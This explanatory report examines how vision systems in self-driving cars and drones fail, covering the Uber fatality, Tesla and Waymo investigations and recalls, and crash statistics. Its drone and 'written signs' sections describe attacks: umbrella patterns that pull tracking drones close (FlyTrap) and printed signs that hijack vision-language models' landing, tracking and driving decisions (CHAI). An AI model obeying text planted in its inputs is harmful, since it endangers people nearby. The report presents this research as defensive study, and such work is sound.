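On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour, with an Uber operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

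The car had eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away, and the software tracked her from then on. The table shows how the software classified her and what path it predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
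| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Not moving, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever its label for her changed, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not calculate her speed. It then predicted that she would stand still or travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. With her earlier positions, it could have detected that she was crossing the road, whatever label it gave her.

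When the software finally placed her in the car's path, it did not brake immediately. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking, because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to step in during the pause, but the software gave no alert when it began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still avoid the collision entirely. Hard braking could no longer do so, and 0.2 seconds before the impact the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking.

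The NTSB's figures show how much these choices mattered. The car needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's braking limits. It was about 46 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction at that point would have left just enough room. At 1.2 seconds, it was a little over 20 metres away. The police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres once the brakes took hold. Immediate hard braking would therefore have made the impact much slower, even if it had not prevented it.

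The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. It attributed every label in the table to radar or lidar, so the crash is not direct evidence that a vision network failed. The harm came from how the rest of the system handled an uncertain label.

Nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of labels, but people often cross roads away from crosswalks. Fortune (2019) quoted investigators as finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the more precise final report, the software could predict such a crossing only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. A tester could have exposed this weakness by pushing a bicycle across a closed track at night. Public road testing had not exposed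 it, although Uber's test cars had already been in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Most were minor rear-end collisions.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which requires the driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. The company began phasing out radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. Tesla also added software that is supposed to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

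The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2024 into four FSD crashes in poor visibility. In one of them, a Model Y killed a pedestrian (CarComplaints.com, *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*). By March 2026 the agency had identified nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. It then upgraded the investigation and widened it from about 2.4 million vehicles to 3,203,754 (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026).

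In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Without a warning, a driver has little reason to take over sooner than usual. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Some of the models Mammen and colleagues tested in simulated glare were similarly overconfident.

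Tesla has since updated the warning software. It concluded from its own analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, the company said that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the loss of performance in glare. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind that claim.

The request is part of a 24-question letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency also asks how far FSD can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and how often the warning software gives false alarms or misses a problem. Another question is about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. A quieter warning seems a strange choice when the cameras' view is failing, although Tesla may have had evidence that drivers were ignoring too many alarms.

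NHTSA gave Tesla an extension to 23 September for eight of its answers, according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). By early December 2026 the agency had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation. It still calls the fault an alleged defect.

The nine crashes do not give a failure rate for FSD. NHTSA selected them because they happened in poor visibility, and people driving without assistance also crash in fog and low sun. To compare FSD with those drivers, the agency would need to know how many miles FSD covers in such conditions, but in its letter it asked only for total miles in each driving mode. The count may also be too low, because Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling kept it from identifying all such crashes consistently.

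A single crash can also be hard to attribute to an automated system. In October 2026 a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, marked with cones and flares, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

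### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, runs cars with nobody at the wheel. By the end of June 2026, they had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver, 92 million of them in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles and the rest in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that its driverless cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas.

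The company made this comparison itself. It takes data on its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and it estimates human crashes from the average rate in the areas where it operates. It counts every crash of a given severity, regardless of who was at fault. Waymo (2025) publishes the federal report number of each crash, so outsiders can check the list.

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had, a difference of 55 crashes. This implies about 58 such crashes for human drivers and 3 for Waymo. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, allowing for chance alone. For crashes in which an airbag deployed, the reported reduction is 82%, or 357 crashes. This implies about 435 crashes for human drivers and 78 for Waymo, and these larger counts narrow the range to roughly 78% to 86%.

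Chance cannot explain differences of this size, but the comparison has other limits. According to an earlier version of the Waymo page, the human crash rates are for surface streets, so the comparison is a poor guide to freeways. The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo can also keep its cars away from floods and bad weather, while many people have to drive to work anyway.

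These figures are not directly comparable with NHTSA's count of nine Tesla crashes, which lacks the mileage total and human benchmark that Waymo's data include. A Tesla driver may also prevent a crash that the software would have caused.

### What a given number of miles can prove

Deaths are so rare that even Waymo's fleet has driven too few miles to show much about its death rate. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND asked how far a fleet would have to drive to show that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. The US rate at the time was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

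If deaths occur independently at a rate r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is

$$e^{-rn}$$

To rule out a rate r with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%. The fleet therefore needs

$$n=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{r}=\frac{3.0}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to nearly 580 million. To show in the same way that the fleet's death rate is at most a fifth of the human one, it would have to drive about 1.4 billion miles without a death.

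Waymo's 271 million miles are just short of the first target. Its category of "serious injury or worse" combines deaths with injuries, so the three crashes do not show whether the zero-death formula applies. The formula also assumes that the car stays the same, but a company changes its software many times over 271 million miles. Some of those miles were therefore driven on older software, and they cannot prove that a newer version is safer, even if it is.

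Serious injuries and airbag deployments are more useful measures than deaths because they are more common, so a change in their rate can be detected over many fewer miles. Over the distance Waymo's cars have driven, human drivers would have had about 435 airbag crashes but, at the national rate, only about three deaths. However, a system could reduce ordinary collisions without reducing the rare ones that kill people.

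### Closed lanes and hidden police officers

In 2026 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes, while their average safety record hardly changed. The Washington Times (2026) reports that six cars entered construction zones around Phoenix in April, and seven drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. It explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that a car might give too much priority to avoiding other hazards, fail to recognise the construction zone, or both.

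Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, according to the recall record *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). But eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then restricted where its cars could drive, and three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. The October and November dates come from *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's account of the company's filings.

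California barred the cars from its freeways that month, and Waymo paused freeway driving across the country. It filed another recall covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company was still working on a permanent fix when it announced the recall. It said none of the autumn incidents had caused a collision or an injury, so they had no effect on its injury statistics.

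A second recall filed the same day followed a crash in May. A Waymo car had correctly stopped for a police officer directing traffic by hand. Passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer, and the car drove on and hit another vehicle. Its software had recognised the signal but had not retained it for long enough. Uber's software had made a related mistake when it stopped using Herzberg's earlier positions. Both systems had to combine current observations with earlier ones, so a test on single images would not have exposed either fault.

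An average can hide much worse performance than this. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 is in some rare condition in which the automated car has 1,000 times the average human crash rate. Elsewhere its rate is 8% of the human average. Relative to human drivers, its overall rate is

$$0.9999\times0.08+0.0001\times1000\approx0.18$$

The company could truthfully report 82% fewer crashes than human drivers, even though more than half of its remaining crashes would happen in that one condition. Fixing that weakness would reduce its crash rate from 18% of the human rate to 8%.

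Discovering such a condition from crash statistics takes many miles. A fleet that drove 271 million miles would spend about 27,000 of them in a condition that accounts for one mile in 10,000. If it had no crashes there, we could be 95% confident only that its crash rate in that condition was below about one per 9,000 miles. A crash every 9,000 miles would be terrible for ordinary driving, even if the fleet's average over all its miles was excellent.

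Waymo found its closed-lane problem before anyone was hurt because it looked at unsafe behaviour as well as crashes. The same is true of some other faults. In December 2025 it recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus could move off before the bus had switched off its red lights or retracted its stop arm (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). In May 2026 it filed another recall because cars on faster roads might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

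But finding a fault does not guarantee that the repair will work. Most of the school-bus violations NHTSA was looking into had occurred with Waymo's update already in place, and in November 2026 the agency began checking whether the update had worked, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### Cameras alone or with radar and lidar

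Radar and lidar could help a car in glare because they send out their own radio waves or laser light instead of relying on sunlight. Radar works well through fog and dust, which can scatter lidar's light. A second camera would help much less, since low sun may blind both cameras at once.

Suppose that in glare a camera misses 30% of the vehicles ahead and a radar misses 2%, and that their errors are independent. If the car reacts when either sensor detects a vehicle, it misses

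$$0.30\times0.02=0.006$$

or 0.6% of them. The real figure would be higher if some vehicles were hard for both sensors to detect. An attacker would also have a harder task, because a pattern or light that deceives the camera usually has no effect on radar.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that extra sensors make a car less safe because the software has to choose between them when their readings conflict. He also points out that people drive with their eyes. Cameras are cheap, so a carmaker can put them on millions of vehicles and collect more data.

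The disagreement he describes is a real engineering problem. A car that brakes whenever either sensor detects an obstacle also brakes for the false alarms of both. If it brakes only when both agree, it has fewer false alarms, but in the glare example it misses

$$1-(0.70\times0.98)=0.314$$

or 31.4% of vehicles, slightly more than with the camera alone. Uber's one-second pause shows how dangerous a crude answer to false alarms can be. But a carmaker does not have to use either rule all the time. It could rely more on radar when the sun is shining into the camera, provided that the software notices the glare. This is the ability that NHTSA suspects Tesla's software of lacking.

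The comparison with human eyes is weaker, because a person who is dazzled usually knows it and can slow down, lower the sun visor or look away. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* calls Tesla's system essentially blind in such conditions. That description fits crashes in which FSD never detected the vehicle ahead, but it is too strong in general, since cameras differ and fog varies in density.

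Field records do not settle the argument about sensors. Waymo's cars use cameras, radar and lidar, but they also differ from Teslas in software, maps and operating areas, so their good record cannot be credited to the extra sensors alone. Radar and lidar did not prevent the Uber crash or keep Waymo's cars out of closed lanes. Extra sensors can help detect a cone, but the software still has to recognize that a row of cones closes the lane.

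Tesla may have much better evidence, because it sold similar cars with and without radar. In a letter, NHTSA has asked Tesla for any reduced-visibility tests from before and after the removal of radar in 2021, and for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency says the document appears particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a system that relies on cameras. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes the request as aimed at the decision to remove radar. The internal document's title is suggestive, but NHTSA has not published the contents, and the title alone does not show how many crashes radar would have prevented.

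### Fleet experience and laboratory tests

A large fleet encounters situations that no tester would think of. Tesla says in a post quoted in NHTSA's letter that its cars worldwide drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. That is about 206 million miles a day, so an event that happens once in a billion miles would occur about every five days. Tesla concludes that FSD can react safely to any strange situation, however rare.

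The first part of this argument is strong, but the conclusion does not follow. A company learns from a rare event only if it finds the recording, recognises what went wrong and fixes the fault without creating another. Tesla has had difficulty identifying crashes consistently, which shows that even the first step can fail. Recordings affected by glare are especially hard to find, because software that doesn't detect that its cameras are impaired will not flag the problem.

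Researchers found the general weakness in poor visibility before crash investigators did. In 2017, seven years before NHTSA opened its investigation, Tian and colleagues reported thousands of steering errors in simulated fog and rain. Only data from real cars could show how often FSD would meet such conditions and whether its warning would come in time. Researchers were also the first to attack signs and depth cameras deliberately, and neither the Tesla investigation nor Waymo's recalls mention such an attack.

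Several failures that depend on context seem to have been discovered first in fleets. According to Waymo's public filings, its recalls for construction zones and hidden police officers stemmed from incidents on the road, and no image benchmark discussed so far would have revealed the underlying failures. These failures involve the meaning of a scene, the memory of an earlier signal, or the choice between two hazards, while most benchmarks only test recognition of what is in a picture.

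The repeated closed-lane incidents show where the two methods could work together. Once a fault has appeared in the fleet, engineers can reproduce it on a test track and vary the spacing of the cones, the light and the surrounding traffic. If a car avoids all of 299 randomly chosen closures, its maker can be 95% confident that the car would enter fewer than one in 100 closures of that kind. A fleet might need months to meet that many by chance. The test doesn't cover kinds of closure that the engineers left out, so the company still has to monitor its cars on the road.

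Finding failures through fleet experience also exposes other people to them. It was only after Herzberg's death that Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions and to brake hard even when it could not avoid a collision. Tesla began developing its update to the visibility warning on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash that had happened seven months earlier.

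## Drones and military vision systems

Armed forces publish much less than car companies about how their vision systems fail, so most public evidence on drones comes from university experiments and a few remarks by officers and manufacturers. Drones are still important to the case for studying these weaknesses, because a soldier under a hostile drone has a strong reason to deceive its camera, whereas attackers may gain little from deceiving a passing car.

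### The view from the air

Objects look small from a drone. A camera with focal length f, measured in pixels, shows an object of width w at distance d with a width of

$$p=\frac{fw}{d}$$

pixels. If f is 1,500, a car 4.5 metres long covers 135 pixels from 50 metres away but only 13.5 from 500 metres. A person seen from directly above, about half a metre across, covers 1.5 pixels at that distance. The angle is also unfamiliar. From above, a car has no visible wheels or number plate, and people take most of their photographs from the ground.

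The networks that cope best with unusual images are mostly very large, and a small drone cannot carry the computers they need. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, advises bidders to assume that a drone can carry a graphics processor and a "small" model. A drone can send its pictures to a larger model on the ground, but an opponent may jam the radio link. The drone then has to act on its own network's answers and confidence scores, and no operator can correct a mistake.

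### A targeting program that was confidently wrong

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program (quoted in Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, 2021). The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view, then several missiles in data from a second sensor almost directly overhead. "It actually was accurate maybe about 25 percent of the time," Simpson said. He was more worried that "it was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

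The remark about confidence can mean two things. If the program's average confidence was 90%, an operator would have expected about 10 errors in 100 answers but got 75. If the program was confident about 90 of every 100 answers, at most 25 of those 90 were right, or 28%. Either way, its confidence gave almost no useful warning. The vision-language models tested in simulated glare were overconfident by nearly as much.

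The account is weak evidence. Simpson did not say how many images there were, how accurate the system was at the original angle or what counted as a correct answer. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed at once, so the new angle alone may not explain the poor result. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* also retells the story with a surface-to-air missile instead of a surface-to-surface missile.

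Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. A carmaker with inadequate training data can photograph more pedestrians, but images of Russian or Chinese missiles are much harder to get. An air force may have plenty of overhead images but very few from other angles, because nobody needed those before. Developers increasingly fill such gaps with artificial images, which may differ from real ones in ways that affect the network's performance.

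### Drones that follow people

Many consumer drones can follow a person and film from a steady distance. Some US police departments use such drones to track people, and stalkers have misused them. The drone's network draws a box around the person in each image, and the drone flies forward or back to keep the box at its original size.

This creates a way to pull the drone closer. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, printed patterns on umbrellas that made the network track a small part of the pattern instead of the person. The box shrank, as it would if the person were walking away, and the drone moved in. If the drone starts at distance d₀ from a person of height h, and the network locks onto a region of height h′, the drone stops at about

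$$d=d_0\,\frac{h'}{h}$$

If a person is 1.7 metres tall and a drone is 12 metres away, a region half the person's height brings the drone to 6 metres away. To bring the drone within half a metre, the region would have to be about 7 centimetres high.

The researchers tested three commercial drones without access to their software and flew each one ten times. They chose 9 metres as the range of a net gun and 6 metres as the range of the projected-light attack DoubleStar. They counted any approach within half a metre as a crash, since a person can hit the drone with the umbrella at that distance.

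| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | started inside | started inside | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | started inside | started inside | 8 of 10 |

Xie and colleagues suspect that the Mini 4 Pro checks its tracking result in a way the two lighter drones do not. The starting distance may also explain part of the difference, since from 2 metres a region 43 centimetres high is small enough to cause a crash. Ten flights are too few to show that the Mini 4 Pro is safe from crashes, because an attack that succeeded a quarter of the time would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of failing all ten times.

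Only one of the patterns worked on these products, although its average success score was just 18.2% on public tracking networks other than the one it was designed for. That was still the highest score of any pattern. With cars, the method that had transferred best in the laboratory failed on every model. Laboratory transfer rates have therefore been poor predictors of both success and failure on products.

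The paper reports a 100% success rate at bringing a drone within half a metre for two networks that the attackers knew fully. For safety, the drone did not fly in that experiment, and someone carried it forward until the bounding box had returned to its original size. The paper also reports 100% success at the 9-metre range for all four networks, but starting distances ran from 6 to 12 metres, so some trials began within that range.

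The attack has a short range. In phone recordings, the patterns worked well up to about 20 metres, and the researchers think 30 or 40 may be possible. From 500 metres, an umbrella a metre wide would cover 3 pixels in the camera described above, too few to show any pattern. An attack on a military drone circling high overhead would need a much larger pattern.

Existing defences did badly. PercepGuard, which checks whether the box behaves like a box around a pedestrian, raised an alarm for 60.7% of basic attacks but only 2.8% of those with patterns designed to evade it. VOGUES, which also checks the person's pose, still caught 52.4% of the adapted attacks, but an ordinary umbrella set it off 66.3% of the time, so an operator would soon learn to ignore its alarms. A third method cleans up each image before tracking, which takes too long for a drone in flight. Defences for tracking seem to be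 at the stage that defences for image classifiers had reached in about 2017.

### Written signs as commands

Vision-language models could help drones and cars interpret situations missing from their training data. But they also read any text in the picture and may treat it as an instruction. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz et al., 2025) measured how often a misleading sign could change a model's decision. The attacker in the study knows the model's written instructions and can test signs on it beforehand, but cannot see its weights.

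They tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5 8B, on three tasks:

- a drone in an emergency has to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one
- CloudTrack, a tracking system for drones, has to find a police car
- DriveLM, a research system for automated driving, has to choose the car's next action.

The drone images came from a simulator, and the driving images were real street photographs with the signs added by computer. The table shows how often the models gave the attacker's chosen answer on images not used to design the signs.

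| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding the police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

Press accounts give slightly different figures. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports 68.1% for landing, 95.5% for tracking and 81.8% for driving, all on images that the researchers used to design the signs. The current version of the paper gives 72.8% for landing on such images. Its introduction still gives 95.5% for tracking, but its tables show about 92%.

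InternVL looks more resistant in the table, but it often gave the attacker's answer even when no sign was present. In the driving task, its error rate was already 33% without the sign, which added only 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was easier to hijack because it reads text better. If so, newer models will not become safer just by becoming more capable. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the study did not test its successors.

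In simulation, the drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign. When the researchers put the words "Safe to land" on a roof covered with debris, the drone landed there in 92% of runs. The only physical trials used a small robot car with another robot in its way. Without a sign, GPT-4o gave the command to drive on for 4.3% of the photographs from the car's camera. This rose to 87.8% with a printed sign on the other robot and to 92.5% with a sign beside the route. For InternVL, the rate rose from 17.4% to 54.3% with the sign on the robot and to 42.1% with the sign beside the route. One answer from GPT-4o included the risk of a collision, followed by the sign as a reason to think it was safe to proceed.

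The Decoder's headline goes further than the evidence, because nobody in this study flew a real drone or tested a production car. The study does show a weakness that older attacks did not exploit. Text attacks succeed because the model's task includes reading text. In a separate landing test with the model LLaVA, a conventional adversarial pattern covering 5.5% of the image raised the error rate only from 0% to 10%, and even one covering 64% raised it only to 40%.

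That also makes the attack hard to block. Burbano and colleagues propose filters that detect text in the picture or suspicious commands in the output, training models to resist such signs, and proofs like those for adversarial patches, but they have not tested any of these. A car cannot simply ignore all text, because it has to obey a road worker's handwritten sign. Accepting only signs from approved people might work in a private home but not in a street or a disaster zone. A drone could also refuse to land wherever a separate detector finds people, but an attacker could then try to deceive the detector.

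### What GARD and SABER have published

DARPA has run two programmes on deliberate deception. It launched one of them, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), in 2019. The launch statement overstated the sticker experiment by saying that alterations to a stop sign had tricked machine learning used by a self-driving car (DARPA, 2019). DARPA's *GARD* rightly says that defences tended to work only against particular attacks. It says the programme would look for defences that worked against broad categories of attack, and for a theory of why networks are vulnerable.

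GARD's public products are mostly tools for testing defences:

- Armory, a platform on which researchers can run the same attacks on different defences
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that existed before GARD and that GARD extended
- APRICOT, a collection of images for studying printed patterns that deceive object detectors
- a set of deliberately broken defences from Google, on which researchers can practise finding faults.

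The broken defences are a sensible idea, because many published defences failed as a result of poor testing by their developers. It is less clear how well the new defences work. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) quotes Matt Turek, a DARPA official, as saying that the GARD programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and passed some tools to the Pentagon's AI office, but he gave no success rates. The Pentagon asked for $10 million for GARD in 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending.

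Its successor is Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), which DARPA announced in March 2025. SABER will set up a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most earlier demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the network. DARPA's *SABER* describes the attacks as not "practically demonstrated in operational settings" and the risks to battlefield systems as "largely unknown", even though the agency had already spent years on the subject. This supports the sceptics who doubted that laboratory attacks reveal much about real ones.

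SABER is designed to address several of those doubts. The red team will work on military test ranges, with varying amounts of information about the target, and must consider all of a vehicle's sensors. A drone may have a thermal camera as well as an ordinary one, and a printed pattern that is obvious in daylight may be invisible in a thermal image. Nathaniel Bastian, who runs the programme, argues in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that researchers have focused too much on the model. An opponent could also interfere with the sensors, the data links or the training data.

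The programme assesses weaknesses but does not develop defences, although the red team will share its findings with the vehicles' operators. It also leaves out language models, so it will not test attacks like those in CHAI.

DARPA plans for SABER to have four months of preparation, nine months of exercises with ground vehicles and then a similar stage with drones. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May 2026, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reports another worth $3.9 million. If the schedule began in May 2026, the drone exercises would start in about June 2027. By early December 2026 DARPA had published no results, and it may never publish many, because SABER operates at the Secret level and participants need the agency's approval before they publish anything.

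The army is already trying out such vehicles. In November 2025, soldiers used vehicles from RACER, DARPA's programme for driving across rough ground, in a large exercise. The SABER questions also list RACER vehicles as an expected test system.

### Evidence from exercises and war

Only anecdotes are public from the war in Ukraine, which should be the best source of evidence because both sides use drones in huge numbers and try to hide from them. Air Force Times quotes Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapon maker who considers autonomous targeting effective in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged". He offered no figures, but a manufacturer has little reason to invent a limit on what such weapons can do. His remark also fits the objection that attackers prefer simple methods. A soldier can hide a vehicle under a net without knowing anything about neural networks, and the net also hides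 it from human observers.

CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) describes an exercise in Morocco in which software helped to cut one targeting decision from two or three hours to three minutes. A person still approved the target, but had far less time to notice if the software had made a mistake with high confidence. Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero told CBS that systems able to fire without human approval already exist, but would not say which operations, if any, had used them.

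The Pentagon's operational test office is a SABER partner, but neither it nor DARPA has released failure rates from the programme. There is also no public, confirmed case of a specially designed pattern deceiving a drone in combat. Secrecy makes it impossible to tell whether such attacks are rare or unreported.

Armies may not be able to tell whether a vision system has malfunctioned or been attacked. If a network misses a tank, the cause could be haze, an unfamiliar angle or a pattern painted on the roof, but the operator sees no detection in any of these cases. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office, warns that this ambiguity could lead to dangerous misjudgements in a crisis. A government might mistake a malfunction for an attack, or overlook a real attack. The study is based on five invented scenarios, not on real incidents. Its recommendations,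 in RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, include reviews after serious incidents and more sharing of information between allies.

### Whether to publish weaknesses

Publishing a weakness can help an opponent exploit it. RAND's researchers worry that easier access to these techniques will strengthen armed groups as well as states. They also found that a country's defences lose credibility if others merely believe its AI systems are vulnerable, which gives governments another reason to keep weaknesses secret.

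Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, made the opposite case in a statement from DARPA (2021). He pointed to cryptography, a field that improved because it let outsiders try to break its methods. The history of image defences supports him, because many have been broken, and armies might now be relying on them if their developers had worked in secret. But the comparison is imperfect, because the owner of a cipher can replace a stolen key in minutes, whereas a flaw in a network remains until someone retrains it and updates every drone that uses it.

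How much a publication helps an attacker depends on what it contains. General methods have been of limited use against unfamiliar products, as the tests on cars and drones showed. Anyone can buy a consumer drone and experiment on it, so keeping research secret would do little to protect owners. Xie and colleagues gave the manufacturers a chance to correct the flaw by reporting it before publication. Opponents cannot easily buy a military drone to practise on, however, and DARPA has good reason to keep secret any list of the patterns that defeat one, because it would save them most of the work of finding an attack.

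The case for hiding overall failure rates is weaker. Without them, legislators and allies have to trust the people who built or bought the system, and civilian developers who use similar networks can't learn from them. A failure rate can still be useful to an enemy. An opponent could learn from Simpson's remarks that a steep viewing angle might defeat the program, though a buyer could also learn to test that angle before trusting the program with a target.

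## What engineers and drivers expect, and what safety rules require

Publishing a weakness protects people only if someone acts on it. Engineers need to know about it to test for it, and drivers need to know when to take over. Even if neither group learns of it, a regulator or a safety standard can still require a company to address it.

### What engineers reported

In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations, usually a machine-learning developer and a security specialist at each. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, health care and government. These organisations should have been better prepared than most, but only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the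 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their machine-learning systems and lacked the right tools for it.

The interviewers also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most. Ten organisations chose poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. Two chose adversarial examples, and none chose adversarial examples made from real objects. The researchers suggest this may be because none of the organisations had cars or drones, so we can learn little about carmakers from the answers.

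Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning software from large companies was already secure against such attacks, and some organisations expected their suppliers to handle the problem. The same is probably true more widely. One engineer did not expect any system to be immune, but wanted to know a system's "confidence levels and expected performance" and the worst that could happen. Hyatt and Lee had argued for much the same information a year earlier.

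*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed a larger sample of 139 practitioners from at least 26 countries, using an anonymous questionnaire. Twenty-four (17%) said that someone or something had circumvented one of their AI systems. Only five of the 24 described an attack on machine learning. The others described data breaches or ordinary computer crime, or gave too little detail to classify.

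Two of those five reports concerned autonomous vehicles whose image recognition errors led to dangerous path planning. Both people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose, so only three of the five may have been attacks. Other attacks may have gone unreported because people took them for ordinary faults.

People who knew more about attacks on machine learning worried more about them, and organisations that had experienced or expected an incident had more protective measures. The case for deliberate study depends on this kind of link between knowledge and action, but a single questionnaire cannot show which came first. An organisation that keeps good incident records, for example, will also notice more incidents.

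To check their method, Grosse and colleagues also asked about a made-up threat, a pattern in the training data that would delete the model after training. Participants rated it as less relevant than the real threats, but some still reported high concern. A high score for concern may therefore mean only that a threat sounded bad. The sample was also unlikely to be typical, because the researchers recruited through their own contacts and online groups, including one for users of a toolkit for attacking and defending networks. Only about eight participants worked for computer vision organisations.

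A more recent survey is too small to show whether engineers have learned much since. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. Those with a security education were more concerned about attacks, while an education in machine learning made no clear difference. The researchers ran six such comparisons, and the result for security education would not be statistically significant after the usual correction for multiple tests.

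### Drivers who treat assistance as self-driving

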